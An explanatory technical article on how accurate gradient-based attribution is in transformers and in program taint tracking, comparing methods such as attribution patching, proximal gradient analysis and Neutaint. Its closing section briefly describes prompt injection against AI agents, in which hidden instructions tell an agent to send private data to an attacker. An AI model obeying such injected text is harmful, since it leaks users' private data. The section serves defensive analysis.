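The gradient term, g · δ, is the attribution patching estimate. The quadratic term corrects for how the gradient changes along the patch. It uses the Hessian *H*, a square table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the derivative for number *i* changes as number *j* increases. Multiplying each entry by the changes in both numbers and adding up the results gives δᵀHδ, which measures the curvature along the patch. The remainder Φ is everything the other two terms leave out.

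If we halve a small patch, the gradient term halves, the quadratic term falls to a quarter, and the cubic remainder falls to about an eighth. Attribution patching is therefore accurate for small patches, and adding the quadratic term improves it further. For a large patch, the remainder can be larger than both terms.

The function used to introduce gradients shows this with one input. When x₁ goes from 2 to 4, the gradient predicts a rise of 11, but the true rise is 10.69. The second derivative at 2 is −0.25, so the quadratic term is ½ × 2² × (−0.25) = −0.5. Adding it gives 10.5, which is closer but slightly too low because the curvature weakens as x₁ grows.

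### Curvature from one more backward pass

Building the whole Hessian is impractical. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, so its Hessian has almost 17 million entries at each position. But the formula needs only the curvature in one direction, and a computer can get that without building the table:

1. Run the model forward and then backward to get the gradient, and keep a record of the backward pass too.
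2. Multiply the gradient by δ and add up. The result is a single number, the attribution patching estimate.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number, treating δ as constant. This gives the derivative of g · δ with respect to the activation, which is the Hessian-vector product Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

The second backward pass works because the gradient is itself the result of a recorded calculation, so backpropagation can differentiate it like any other.

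The head from before outputs (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the contrast prompt, so δ is (−2, 1). Suppose the metric is now the product of the two numbers, a₁a₂. Patching lowers it from 3 to 2, a true effect of −1. The gradient is (a₂, a₁), which is (1, 3) on the clean prompt, so attribution patching predicts −2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = +1, which has the wrong sign.

For the correction, g · δ is −2a₂ + a₁. Its derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are 1 and −2, so Hδ is (1, −2). The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with δ, which is −4/2 = −2. The corrected estimate is 1 − 2 = −1, which is exact because a product of two numbers has no cubic term.

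### Dividing the patch into steps

The gradient and the Hessian both describe the function near the clean activation, so adding the Hessian term may not correct the gradient's error when the patch is large. In the saturated attention example, the weight fell by 0.96, but the gradient, taken where the curve is flat, predicted a drop of only 0.01. The second derivative is also tiny there, so the quadratic term raises the predicted drop only to 0.06.

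Zhang and Wang therefore also test a multi-step version. It divides the patch into *K* equal steps, takes a new gradient and a new Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adds up the results:

$$\hat I_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\,g_k\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H_k\,\delta\right]$$

With five steps, the predicted drop in the attention weight is 0.99, which is somewhat closer to the true 0.96 than the 0.90 from averaging five gradients.

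Each of the *K* steps is *K* times shorter than the full patch, so its cubic remainder is about K³ times smaller, and the total error is about K² times smaller. Going from one step to two in the logarithm example reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.04, nearly a factor of five. The exact bound depends on how quickly the Hessian changes along the patch, which nobody knows in advance. When Zhang and Wang estimated that rate from three points per patch, the resulting bound held for 82% of the head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

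### Fourteen combinations of model and task

Their experiments cover five model families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks are the indirect object task, the "later year" task and factual recall. In the indirect object task, the contrast prompt swaps the names. In the other two, it replaces one token near the start with a random one. The metric is the log-probability of the correct next token.

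The top-5 relative error measures accuracy. It is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects across all heads. If the true effects range from −1 to 3 and the five estimates are off by 0.8 on average, the top-5 relative error is 20%.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
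|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
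| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Attribution patching's error ranges from 7% to 69%. On the indirect object task, five correction steps remove 60–84% of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that the cubic remainder dominates, so a one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. One step is therefore not a safe default. Five steps reduce the error in this model to only slightly below that of attribution patching itself.

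The factual results are harder to explain. They have the largest errors, and the correction removes little of them. In Gemma-2-9B, five steps do no better than one, although a cubic remainder should have become about 25 times smaller. Perhaps the metric changes too abruptly along the patch for five points to capture. But integrated gradients along one head's own path should also approach the true effect as points are added, and it was still off by 18.5% with 35 points on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M. Some of the error in the table may therefore come from a mismatch between the estimates and the reference, not from linearization.

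The errors are also concentrated in the heads that matter most. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error over all heads was about 4% of a head's own effect, and the one-step correction reduced it to about 1%. But a low average error over all components is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for the few components a researcher is looking for.

### Which nonlinear operations cause the error

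Zhang and Wang's central claim is that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, not from curvature at the component itself. They tested this on the inputs to MLP neurons, the values the layer passes through its nonlinear function *f*. For each neuron, they compared the curvature of *f* with the curvature of the metric, which also depends on every later layer. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, depending on the model, and nearly uncorrelated with that of *f* (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the curvature of *f* gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. They conclude that repairs based on local information are incomplete, and they count AtP\* among these.

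The model multiplies an attention head's output by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Both steps are linear, so any nonlinearity in the output's effect comes later.

For neurons, the evidence is weaker than it looks. If *z* is the neuron's input, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2L}{dz^2} = L''(f)\,f'(z)^2 + L'(f)\,f''(z)$$

The neuron's own contribution is the second product, which is the local curvature f″(z) times L′(f), the metric's sensitivity to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang's comparison uses f″(z) alone. Since L′(f) differs from neuron to neuron, a low correlation doesn't show that the neuron's own contribution is small.

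Another of their results suggests that it is large. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for estimates at the neurons' inputs and 6.2% for estimates at their outputs. Patching either has the same effect on the model, so the estimates differ only in whether they treat the neuron's own nonlinear function as linear. Applying the one-step correction at the input still left an error of 15.6%. Measuring at the output, as Kramár and colleagues do, was more accurate and needs no extra backward pass.

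Researchers have long suspected that normalisation, one of the later operations, causes some of this error, and Nanda called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation. If a patch multiplies the whole stream by a constant, the division undoes the change, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

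Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by replacing LayerNorm's standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, and training GPT-2 briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Estimates of a head's direct effect on the logits, which had been off by about half in the original GPT-2 Small, became exact.

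Removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object prompts, applying attribution patching to the residual stream before each layer, where it is known to do badly. The average error was slightly larger than in a model that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, though the difference was much smaller than the variation between layers. Normalisation therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error, although the extra training may have changed other parts of the model and the test covers only one small model.

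Tanyel and Ayvaz's measurements at the end of the network fit this. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and one matrix separate the residual stream from the logits. Replacing the whole state there had an average effect that differed from the gradient's prediction by a median of 0.05–3.8%, depending on the model. If the last step is this close to linear, the large errors must arise earlier, in the attention and MLP layers.

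They took the gradient midway between the two states, which removes the quadratic term without a Hessian. The start and end of the patch are equally far from the midpoint in opposite directions, so curvature raises or lowers the metric by the same amount at both and drops out of the difference. In the logarithm example, the gradient at the midpoint predicts a rise of 10.67, closer to the true 10.69 than the one-step correction's 10.5.

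### Predicting which estimates are wrong

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of this term divided by the size of the attribution patching estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

A high score means an unreliable estimate, despite the name. At 0.1, the first term that attribution patching leaves out is a tenth of the estimate. At 1, it is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. The product example has a score of 2, and its estimate had the wrong sign. The saturated attention weight has a score of about 5, which shows that its estimate is unreliable even though the one-step correction hardly improves it.

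In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. At these rates, the threshold would flag 400 of 1,000 components, about 144 of them with large errors, and miss about 18 other large errors. In another experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so researchers would find it hard to predict how many they would have to recheck.

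Zhang and Wang recommend scoring everything with attribution patching, then correcting only the estimates flagged as suspicious. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, with a stricter threshold of 0.1, this achieved 97% of the full correction's improvement using 28% of its compute.

Such a correction improves the estimate for L4H11 (head 11 of layer 4) in that model. This head has the 7th largest true effect of the 144 heads, 0.765. Attribution patching gives it a score of 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so keeping only the top 20 heads would exclude it. Its reliability score of 1.32 is well above the threshold. The one-step correction raises its estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, and its rank to 12th.

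The underestimate is likely due to how GPT-2 Small solves the task. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), early heads detect which name appears twice. Later heads use this information to turn the attention of a final group of heads away from that name, and the final group copies the other name to the output. An early head therefore influences the answer by changing where later heads attend, so its effect passes through several more softmax operations, all of which the gradient treats as linear.

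The correction hardly changes the overall ranking. The corrected ranking's correlation with the true ranking is 0.567, compared with 0.568 for attribution patching. The correction helps near the cutoff, where the overlap with the true top 20 rises from 19 heads to all 20. The five-step version also led to better circuits than EAP and EAP-IG on both of the MIB benchmark's measures, in five of six settings from that benchmark.

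A taint tracker can't make the mistake with L4H11, because its rules don't depend on the size of the change. Derivatives combine exactly from one operation to the next only when the change is vanishingly small. But the tracker would give all 144 heads the same label, which doesn't distinguish the 7th most important head from the 27th or the last. To rank components, a method has to take the size of the change into account, and linearization error can arise when it does.

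### Correcting many components at once

The second backward pass gives the quadratic term for one component. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for the five-step correction, the same as for integrated gradients with ten points. They consider integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, yet they ran the five-step correction on it, which they say batching made feasible. The second backward pass starts from the changes to all components together, and each component then gets its own part of the resulting product.

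However, this part also includes interactions, which are the effects of other components' changes on a component's gradient. In the product example, suppose the two numbers belong to different components. Patching the first alone changes the metric by −2, and patching the second alone changes it by +3. Attribution patching gets both right because the product is linear in each number separately. A shared pass would add a correction of −1 to each, changing the correct estimates to −3 and +2.

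A component's interactions with other components can be much larger than its own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared the two on the indirect object task in Qwen3-8B. In a set of 32 heads, a head's combined interactions with the others were typically about 6 times its own curvature. In the full set of 1,152 heads, they were 77 times its own curvature.

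Correcting each component separately avoids the interactions but may have little advantage over activation patching, which has no linearization error and takes one forward pass per component, less work than a backward pass. In the same study, a four-step correction of 256 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B took about 132 seconds on the indirect object task, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds. The one-step correction took 19 seconds but also covered only 256 neurons. Zhang and colleagues instead use a small number of exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

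Interactions also matter when a researcher patches several components together. In the product example, the separate effects of −2 and +3 add up to +1, but patching both numbers changes the metric by −1. The difference is the interaction, which Zhang and Wang's correction leaves out by design, so their error bounds apply to components patched one at a time and not to a circuit that works as a unit. The number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure the interaction for every pair grows with the square of the number of components.

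Their main experiments also change only single tokens, such as one name or one random word. In a smaller test, they replaced landmark names that span several tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The one-step correction reduced the average error by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M. This is encouraging, but both models are small. A contrast prompt that rewrites a whole sentence would also usually produce larger patches, for which a short Taylor expansion is least reliable.

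## Gradients used in place of taint labels in ordinary programs

Almost every operation in a transformer has a derivative, but ordinary programs mostly work on whole numbers. They mask bits, take remainders and look things up in tables, and most of these operations have no useful derivative. Ryan and colleagues defined a substitute, the proximal gradient, and called their method proximal gradient analysis (PGA). They replaced the labels in DataFlowSanitizer, an existing taint tracker, with these gradients and left the rest of the tracker unchanged, so their tests compare labels and gradients directly.

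### Derivatives of whole-number operations

PGA gives the source a derivative of 1 and passes derivatives forward through the run, as a taint tracker does with labels. Suppose an operation *f* receives a value *x* with derivative *dx*. PGA computes *f* at up to five nearby points, spaced *dx* apart, and chooses the step *i* with the lowest cost:

$$i^* = \arg\min_{1 \le i \le 5}\Big[-\big|f(x + i\,dx) - f(x)\big| + \tfrac12 (i\,dx)^2\Big], \qquad dy = \frac{f(x + i^* dx) - f(x)}{i^*}$$

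The first term favours points where the result changes a lot, and the second favours points close to *x*. The result's derivative, *dy*, is the change at the chosen point divided by the number of steps. (To save time, the actual tool stops at the first point where the result changes, which Ryan and colleagues found to give the same choices.)

The spacing matters because *x* may not be able to take every value. If the program has just multiplied its input by 4, then *x* can only move in steps of 4. The table shows two short programs, both with an input of 0:

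| | Multiply by 2, then mod 4 | Multiply by 4, then mod 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative after multiplying | 2 | 4 |
| Points sampled | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 |
| Results of mod 4 | 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Final derivative | 2 | 0 |
| Taint label | T | T |

In the first program, the nearest point already changes the result by 2, so the derivative is 2. In the second, the result is 0 for every input, and PGA correctly finds no influence, while the taint label wrongly marks the result as influenced. The chain rule would also be wrong here. It would give a derivative of 4, because the remainder function has a slope of 1 between its jumps.

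PGA keeps two derivatives for each source, one for raising it and one for lowering it, because they can differ. If a program divides 3 by 4 and drops the remainder, raising the 3 to 4 changes the result from 0 to 1, but lowering it to 2 leaves the result at 0.

Five samples can miss a real dependence. For example, the operation *x* AND 64 keeps only one bit of the byte *x*. If *x* is 0, the samples 1 to 5 all give 0, so the derivative is 0, although setting *x* to 255 would give 64. This is much like saturation in a transformer.

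### Memory loads and branches

The tool stores derivatives in shadow memory. When a program loads a value, the tool loads the value's derivative too. If that derivative is zero but the address has a nonzero one, PGA sets the loaded value's derivative to 1. This works like pointer tainting and can over-taint in the same way. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, since the neighbouring cells of a table can contain anything. Ryan and colleagues suggest sampling those cells instead but didn't implement it.

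At a branch, PGA sets a derivative to zero if it comes from samples that would have made the program take the other path. Suppose *x* is 10 and the program tests whether *x* is greater than 10. The next sample, 11, would lead to code that this run never executed, so PGA can't determine what that code would have done. It therefore misses influence through branches, as most taint trackers do.

### Accuracy on seven file parsers

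The accuracy test used seven programs that read compressed files, images, PDFs, XML and compiled code. Every byte of the input file was a source, and every branch condition was a sink. The reference was the byte-altering experiment described earlier, so influence through branches didn't count for or against either method.

The table gives precision, recall and F1 score, in that order, as percentages. "Binary gradients" is a version of PGA that rounds every derivative to 0 or 1.

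| Program | DataFlowSanitizer | libdft | Binary gradients | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minigzip | 29 / 60 / 39 | 42 / 29 / 34 | 41 / 15 / 22 | 63 / 51 / 57 |
| djpeg | 22 / 100 / 37 | timed out | 62 / 63 / 62 | 60 / 83 / 69 |
| mutool | 63 / 61 / 62 | 70 / 32 / 44 | 87 / 50 / 63 | 86 / 51 / 64 |
| xmllint | 62 / 99 / 76 | timed out | 91 / 87 / 89 | 94 / 91 / 92 |
| objdump | 37 / 93 / 52 | 47 / 67 / 55 | 51 / 66 / 58 | 66 / 77 / 71 |
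| strip | 20 / 96 / 33 | 26 / 59 / 36 | 42 / 72 / 53 | 50 / 86 / 63 |
| size | 37 / 95 / 53 | 20 / 59 / 30 | 54 / 76 / 63 | 62 / 91 / 74 |

The F1 scores that Ryan and colleagues published for libdft on the first four programs it completed are half of what its precision and recall imply, so the table uses recalculated scores. Ryan and colleagues rank libdft below DataFlowSanitizer, but with the recalculated scores it is slightly ahead on objdump and strip. Full gradients still have the highest F1 score on every program.

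On all seven programs, full gradients have higher precision than DataFlowSanitizer, by 30 percentage points on average, but lower recall, by about 11 points. The F1 score rises by about 20 points on average, though only by 2 on mutool.

If strip had 100 real flows from input bytes to branches, DataFlowSanitizer would find 96 of them and mark about 384 false ones. PGA would find 86 and mark about 86 false ones. Someone studying how the program works would probably prefer PGA's list, while someone who must not miss an attack might prefer DataFlowSanitizer's.

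Ryan and colleagues describe PGA's recall as slightly lower and attribute the loss to derivatives that wrongly come out as zero because of the fixed sampling and the simplified rule for loads. PGA's precision comes from derivatives that are correctly zero. These occurred most often at AND, remainder, subtraction, multiplication and shift operations, which can discard part of a value or cancel it. PGA still led the taint tracker by about 18 points on average at the highest optimization level tested, even though the compiler could have narrowed the gap by removing some of these operations before the program ran.

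Comparing full PGA with its binary version shows how much of the gain comes from the sizes of the derivatives. The binary version uses the same sampling method but discards those sizes, so it samples the wrong points. In the program that multiplies by 4 and then takes mod 4, it samples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and finds an influence that doesn't exist. In a program that multiplies by 8 and then divides by 8, dropping the remainder, it samples the same five points, gets 0 each time and misses a real influence, which full PGA finds by sampling 8 first.

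Average F1 scores are 50% for DataFlowSanitizer, 59% for binary gradients and 70% for full gradients. Sampling each operation therefore accounts for 9 of the 20 points gained, and keeping the size of the derivative accounts for the other 11. The test counts any nonzero derivative as a flow, so keeping the size helps only by identifying more accurately which later derivatives are zero. On minigzip, binary gradients did much worse than ordinary taint labels.

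### What the size of a derivative is good for

Other experiments used the derivatives to rank bytes. In a bug search, Ryan and colleagues recorded which input bytes flowed into risky operations, such as memory allocations and shifts. With PGA, they altered the 128 bytes with the largest derivatives, in the direction each derivative indicated. With taint labels, which give neither a ranking nor a direction, they picked 128 bytes at random and set them to 0 or 255. The gradient search found 22 bugs, and the taint search found 15 of them. Developers confirmed 20 of the 22, 17 of which they had already fixed in the latest versions.

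A similar fuzzing test tried all 256 values for each selected byte. Over 100,000 altered inputs, the gradient version reached new code about 10% faster on average, and on `strip` it reached 56% more.

Derivatives can also expose information leaks. In objdump, the size of a memory allocation had a derivative of about one million with respect to one byte of a file header, so anyone who can watch the program's memory use could work out the byte. The derivative stays large only while the byte is between 48 and 57, the codes for the digits 0 to 9. Memory use rises steadily over that range because the program reads the byte as part of a written number.

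The test on known vulnerabilities is weaker evidence for gradients than its score suggests. PGA found the dangerous flow in 19 of 21 cases and taint tracking in 17. Both missed the same two, where the influence went through branches. In the two cases that only PGA found, both in an image compressor, the taint trackers marked so many values that they ran out of labels and crashed. DataFlowSanitizer stores each label in two bytes, which allows about 65,000 labels. PGA has the same limit, but it tracks fewer values and reuses a label when an operation leaves the derivative unchanged.

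For a single source, PGA took about 3% longer than DataFlowSanitizer on average and used about 1.5% more memory, with a worst case of about 22% for both time and memory. On xmllint, PGA was 5% faster, presumably because a zero derivative ends the tracking early. With either tool, programs took nearly twice as long as without tracking.

The larger drawback is that the tool follows only one source at a time. A thousand-byte file needs a thousand runs, which take about as long as 1,900 ordinary runs. That is about a fifth of the ten thousand runs needed to alter every byte in ten ways. Backpropagation in a transformer doesn't have this limitation.

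### Gradients of a learned model

She, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neutaint*, take gradients from a neural network that imitates the program. They run the program on about 2,000 inputs from a fuzzer and record which branches it takes. A small network, with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, then learns to predict the branches from the input bytes. Backpropagation through the network gives the derivative of each predicted branch *i* with respect to each byte *j*, and a byte's score is the sum over all branches:

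$$S_j = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The absolute values keep opposite effects on different branches from cancelling.

The main test measures how well each tool finds hot bytes, the bytes with the most influence on the program overall. She et al. assumed that these are the bytes in the structured parts of a file, such as its header, and measured what share of each tool's top 5% fell there. Neutaint averaged 68% on six programs. libdft averaged 58% on five, because it couldn't finish the sixth, an image decoder on which Neutaint scored 29%. On the five programs that both completed, Neutaint averaged 76%. Including training time, Neutaint was about 40 times faster than libdft with a graphics processor and 10 times faster without one.

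Ryan and colleagues repeated the hot-byte test on four programs with PGA:

| Program | Neutaint | PGA |
|---|---|---|
| mutool | 73% | 99% |
| xmllint | 76% | 1% |
| djpeg | 37% | 33% |
| miniunz | 71% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 44% |

They attribute this to Neutaint learning from many runs, while PGA analyzes only one. A byte that determines which of two file types is processed may have little effect within a single run, where the type is already fixed. PGA's 1% on xmllint is surprising because its F1 score for individual flows was highest on that program. Evidently, a method can trace one run accurately and still rank bytes badly by their influence across runs.

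Neutaint has the opposite weakness. On individual flows in the seven file parsers, its precision was between 0.2% and 7%, its recall between 19% and 69%, and its best F1 score 12%. The number of possible flows probably explains much of this. One of the programs in *Neutaint*, readelf, has 7,467 input bytes and 2,122 branches, or almost 16 million pairs, and 2,000 runs are too few to determine which pairs are real flows. The network's gradient is also rarely exactly zero, so many unrelated pairs get a nonzero score. When the scores are added up over all branches, these errors raise every byte's total somewhat, but the influential bytes can still stand out.

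She et al. report a far better result for individual flows. On four programs, three of them tiny, Neutaint detected 98.7% of the flows, compared with 78% for Triton, the best of three taint trackers. This test used more training data, 5,000 inputs for only 50 sinks. It also ignored false positives, so a tool that marked everything would have scored 100%.

Some of the extra flows Neutaint found, however, are ones that most taint trackers can't detect. In TinyXML, a slash in the input makes the program set a variable to the constant CLOSING, and a later branch tests that variable. The constant has no label, so a taint tracker misses the connection. Neutaint doesn't analyze individual operations and needs only training runs with and without the slash to learn the correlation between the slash and the variable's value.

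Learning from whole runs can also prevent over-tainting. The decompression library zlib adds input bytes to a variable in a loop and shifts the old bits out as it uses them. The distance that zlib decodes from this variable depends only on the two newest bytes, but a simple taint rule for shifts keeps the old bytes' labels, so the variable appears to depend on more and more of the file.

Researchers disagree about how useful such learned gradients are for fuzzing. In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) tested NEUZZ, which uses a similar network, and related fuzzers on 23 programs. They found that the original performance claims didn't hold and that standard fuzzers almost always did better. They also object to the method itself, because a smooth model differs from the real program exactly at the branches and jumps that matter most for fuzzing.

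NEUZZ's developers replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) that faulty code and poorly chosen training data had severely impaired their tool. In their own rerun, NEUZZ covered 2% to 34% more code than AFL, an older standard fuzzer, on four programs. This partly answers the comparison with AFL, but the rerun didn't include newer fuzzers such as AFL++. According to the reply, the learned model also needs training inputs that all come from one starting file and differ by only a few bytes. Its gradients therefore describe the program's behaviour only near that file.

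### Influence measured in bits

Quantitative information flow measures influence by how much the output reveals about the source. In *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, McCamant and Ernst (2008) treat a program run as a network of pipes, where each pipe's capacity is the number of bits that a value can carry. They measure influence as the largest number of bits that could flow from the secret input to the public output.

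Suppose a program reads a secret 32-bit number, keeps only its last bit and writes that bit to three places in the output. Bit-level taint tracking marks three output bits, but the maximum flow from the secret to the output is 1 bit, because all three are copies of the same bit. In *Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems*, McCamant (2008) points out that tainting only checks whether any path exists through the network of data flows. The maximum-flow calculation also finds the network's narrowest point, here the single bit, which shows a developer where to look in the code.

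Bits measure how much information an output reveals about an input, while a derivative measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. If y = 1,000x, the derivative is 1,000, and if y = x, it is 1, but *y* reveals *x* completely in both cases. The derivative is useful to a developer trying to push a value past a limit, but protecting a password requires knowing the number of bits revealed. A photograph's appearance can be a misleading guide to how much information it retains. MIT CSAIL's *Quantitative information flow measurement* describes a test of four ways to disguise a face. Two left less than 1% of the original information. The other two, one of which swirled the image, may have left all of it, and reversing the swirl made the face much more recognisable.

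Measuring influence in bits can also settle cases that a yes-or-no label can't, such as the jump table in tcpdump. The first byte of a packet can select at most 256 destinations, which is 8 bits of influence over the jump, while an attacker who can choose any 32-bit address has 32 bits. McCamant notes that Newsome and Song used this kind of measure to distinguish legitimate influence on a program's control flow from a takeover.

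McCamant and Ernst's tool, Flowcheck, also includes influence through branches and pointers, using static analysis and a few notes from the developer. Its bound can be too high but never too low for the run it observed. McCamant reports that Flowcheck's running time grows in proportion to the length of the run, and used it on programs of up to half a million lines, although Ryan and colleagues think quantitative methods require too much computation for large programs.

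Ryan and colleagues compared Flowcheck with PGA on the same seven file parsers. Flowcheck doesn't distinguish individual bytes, so they combined the flows from all bytes for both tools:

| Program | Flowcheck F1 | PGA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| minigzip | 52% | 66% |
| djpeg | 60% | 73% |
| mutool | 73% | 74% |
| xmllint | 14% | 97% |
| objdump | 66% | 77% |
| strip | 56% | 75% |
| size | 69% | 82% |

PGA's average lead is 22 points, but much of it comes from xmllint, where Flowcheck found only 8% of the real flows. Without that program, the lead is about 12 points. The comparison may also be unfair to Flowcheck. If the reference again left out influence through branches, any such influence that Flowcheck correctly detected would have counted as a false positive. An F1 score also reduces Flowcheck's measurement in bits to a yes or no, so the test is weak evidence of how well Flowcheck measures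 the amount of influence.

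## Taint labels carried through a language model

Labels spread even faster in a transformer than in a long program run. Softmax gives a positive weight to every token a head can attend to, so the OR rule passes on all their labels.

Suppose a model reads "The old Colosseum is in", with one token per word, and each token starts with its own label. One attention layer changes the label sets as follows:

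| Position | Token | Before attention | After one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | old | {2} | {1, 2} |
| 3 | Colosseum | {3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 4 | is | {4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 5 | in | {5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |

The last position, where the model predicts "Rome", now has all five labels. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so no label disappears, and every later component at this position receives all five.

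Whether these labels are errors depends on how large an effect has to be to count. Suppose that replacing the tokens one at a time lowers the log-probability of "Rome" by 0.01, 0.02, 2.3, 0.05 and 0.9. If any change counts, all five labels are correct, and precision and recall are both 100%. If only changes above 0.1 count, only the labels for "Colosseum" and "in" are correct, so precision is 40% and recall is 100%. Most unwanted labels in a transformer mark real but tiny dependences, unlike the false label on x − x, which marks a dependence that doesn't exist.

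### Masks and attention windows

Causal masking stops tokens from attending to later ones, so a token's label never reaches earlier positions. In the table, 10 of the 25 combinations of position and label are missing for this reason, and the share approaches half as the prompt gets longer. If the sink is a head at position 2, the labels correctly rule out the last three tokens. But the prediction comes from the last position, which can attend to the whole prompt, so the mask excludes no labels there.

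Some models limit certain layers to a sliding window of recent tokens and set all attention weights outside it to zero. With a window of three tokens, the last position has only the labels {3, 4, 5} after one layer. Position 3 then has {1, 2, 3}, so the second layer adds labels 1 and 2 to the last position. In general, *L* layers with a window of *w* tokens reach back *L*(*w* − 1) tokens, so twenty layers with a window of 1,000 tokens reach back almost 20,000. Many models mix windowed and unrestricted layers, and one unrestricted layer is enough to give the last position every label.

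### Cutting off small contributions

The obvious repair is to pass on a label only when the attention weight is above some cut-off. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, give a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If the stream at an earlier position *s* changes slightly, a head's output at position *t* changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}_t}{\partial x_s} = a_{ts}\,W_O\left[W_V + \frac{(v_s - \bar v_t)\,q_t^\top W_K}{\sqrt d}\right]$$

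Here x_s is the normalised stream at *s*, v̄_t is the weighted average of the values the head reads, and the *W*s are the head's learned matrices. The first term in the brackets is the influence through the value at *s*, and the second is the influence through the key. Both are multiplied by the attention weight a_ts, so a small change at *s* has almost no effect through a head that gives the token almost no weight. Xu and colleagues extend this to many layers and describe the result as quantitative taint propagation, in which each attention weight scales the taint passed along it.

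The formula only limits the influence from above, though, and a cut-off can err in both directions. Suppose the model in the example has a single head, and its weights at the last position are 0.50, 0.02, 0.04, 0.14 and 0.30. Different cut-offs then give:

| Cut-off | Tokens that keep their label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all five | 40% | 100% |
| 0.03 | The, Colosseum, is, in | 50% | 100% |
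| 0.1 | The, is, in | 33% | 50% |
| 0.2 | The, in | 50% | 50% |

No cut-off selects only "Colosseum" and "in", because two unimportant tokens get more attention than "Colosseum" does. The large weight on "The" is realistic, since many heads give the first token a lot of attention whatever that token is. Small weights can also add up. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 200 tokens gives each a weight of 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.01 would remove every label, even though those tokens together determine the head's output.

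Measuring the size of each contribution, instead of the attention weight alone, helps with tokens like "The", whose value vector may be close to zero. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds graphs this way, working backward from the prediction and keeping only the connections that contribute more than a threshold. The method needs no contrast prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses the method to study multilingual models, reports that it tends to find larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does. Path patching is a form of activation patching for connections. The difference is probably partly because no contrast prompt filters out generic components, such as the head that only registers that the answer must be a place.

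Xu and colleagues also proved that attention weights alone can't establish whether a model's answer depends on a token. A head can put almost all of its attention on a token without using it, for example if its output matrix discards the information from that token. In the opposite case, a head gives a token a weight of about two in a billion, yet replacing the token flips the model's answer. The near-zero weight also makes the gradient misleading. They compare this case to a program branch that the run didn't take.

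The second case may be rare in practice. Each of the 11,746 passages that influenced the output of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, got at least 1% of the attention in 11 or more heads. But a passage can contain many tokens, and its share of attention is the sum of theirs, so this is weaker evidence about single tokens.

### Labels in AI agents

Developers already carry taint labels through language models in AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools such as email or web search. The main worry is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If the agent has access to private data, the instructions might be to send that data to the attacker.

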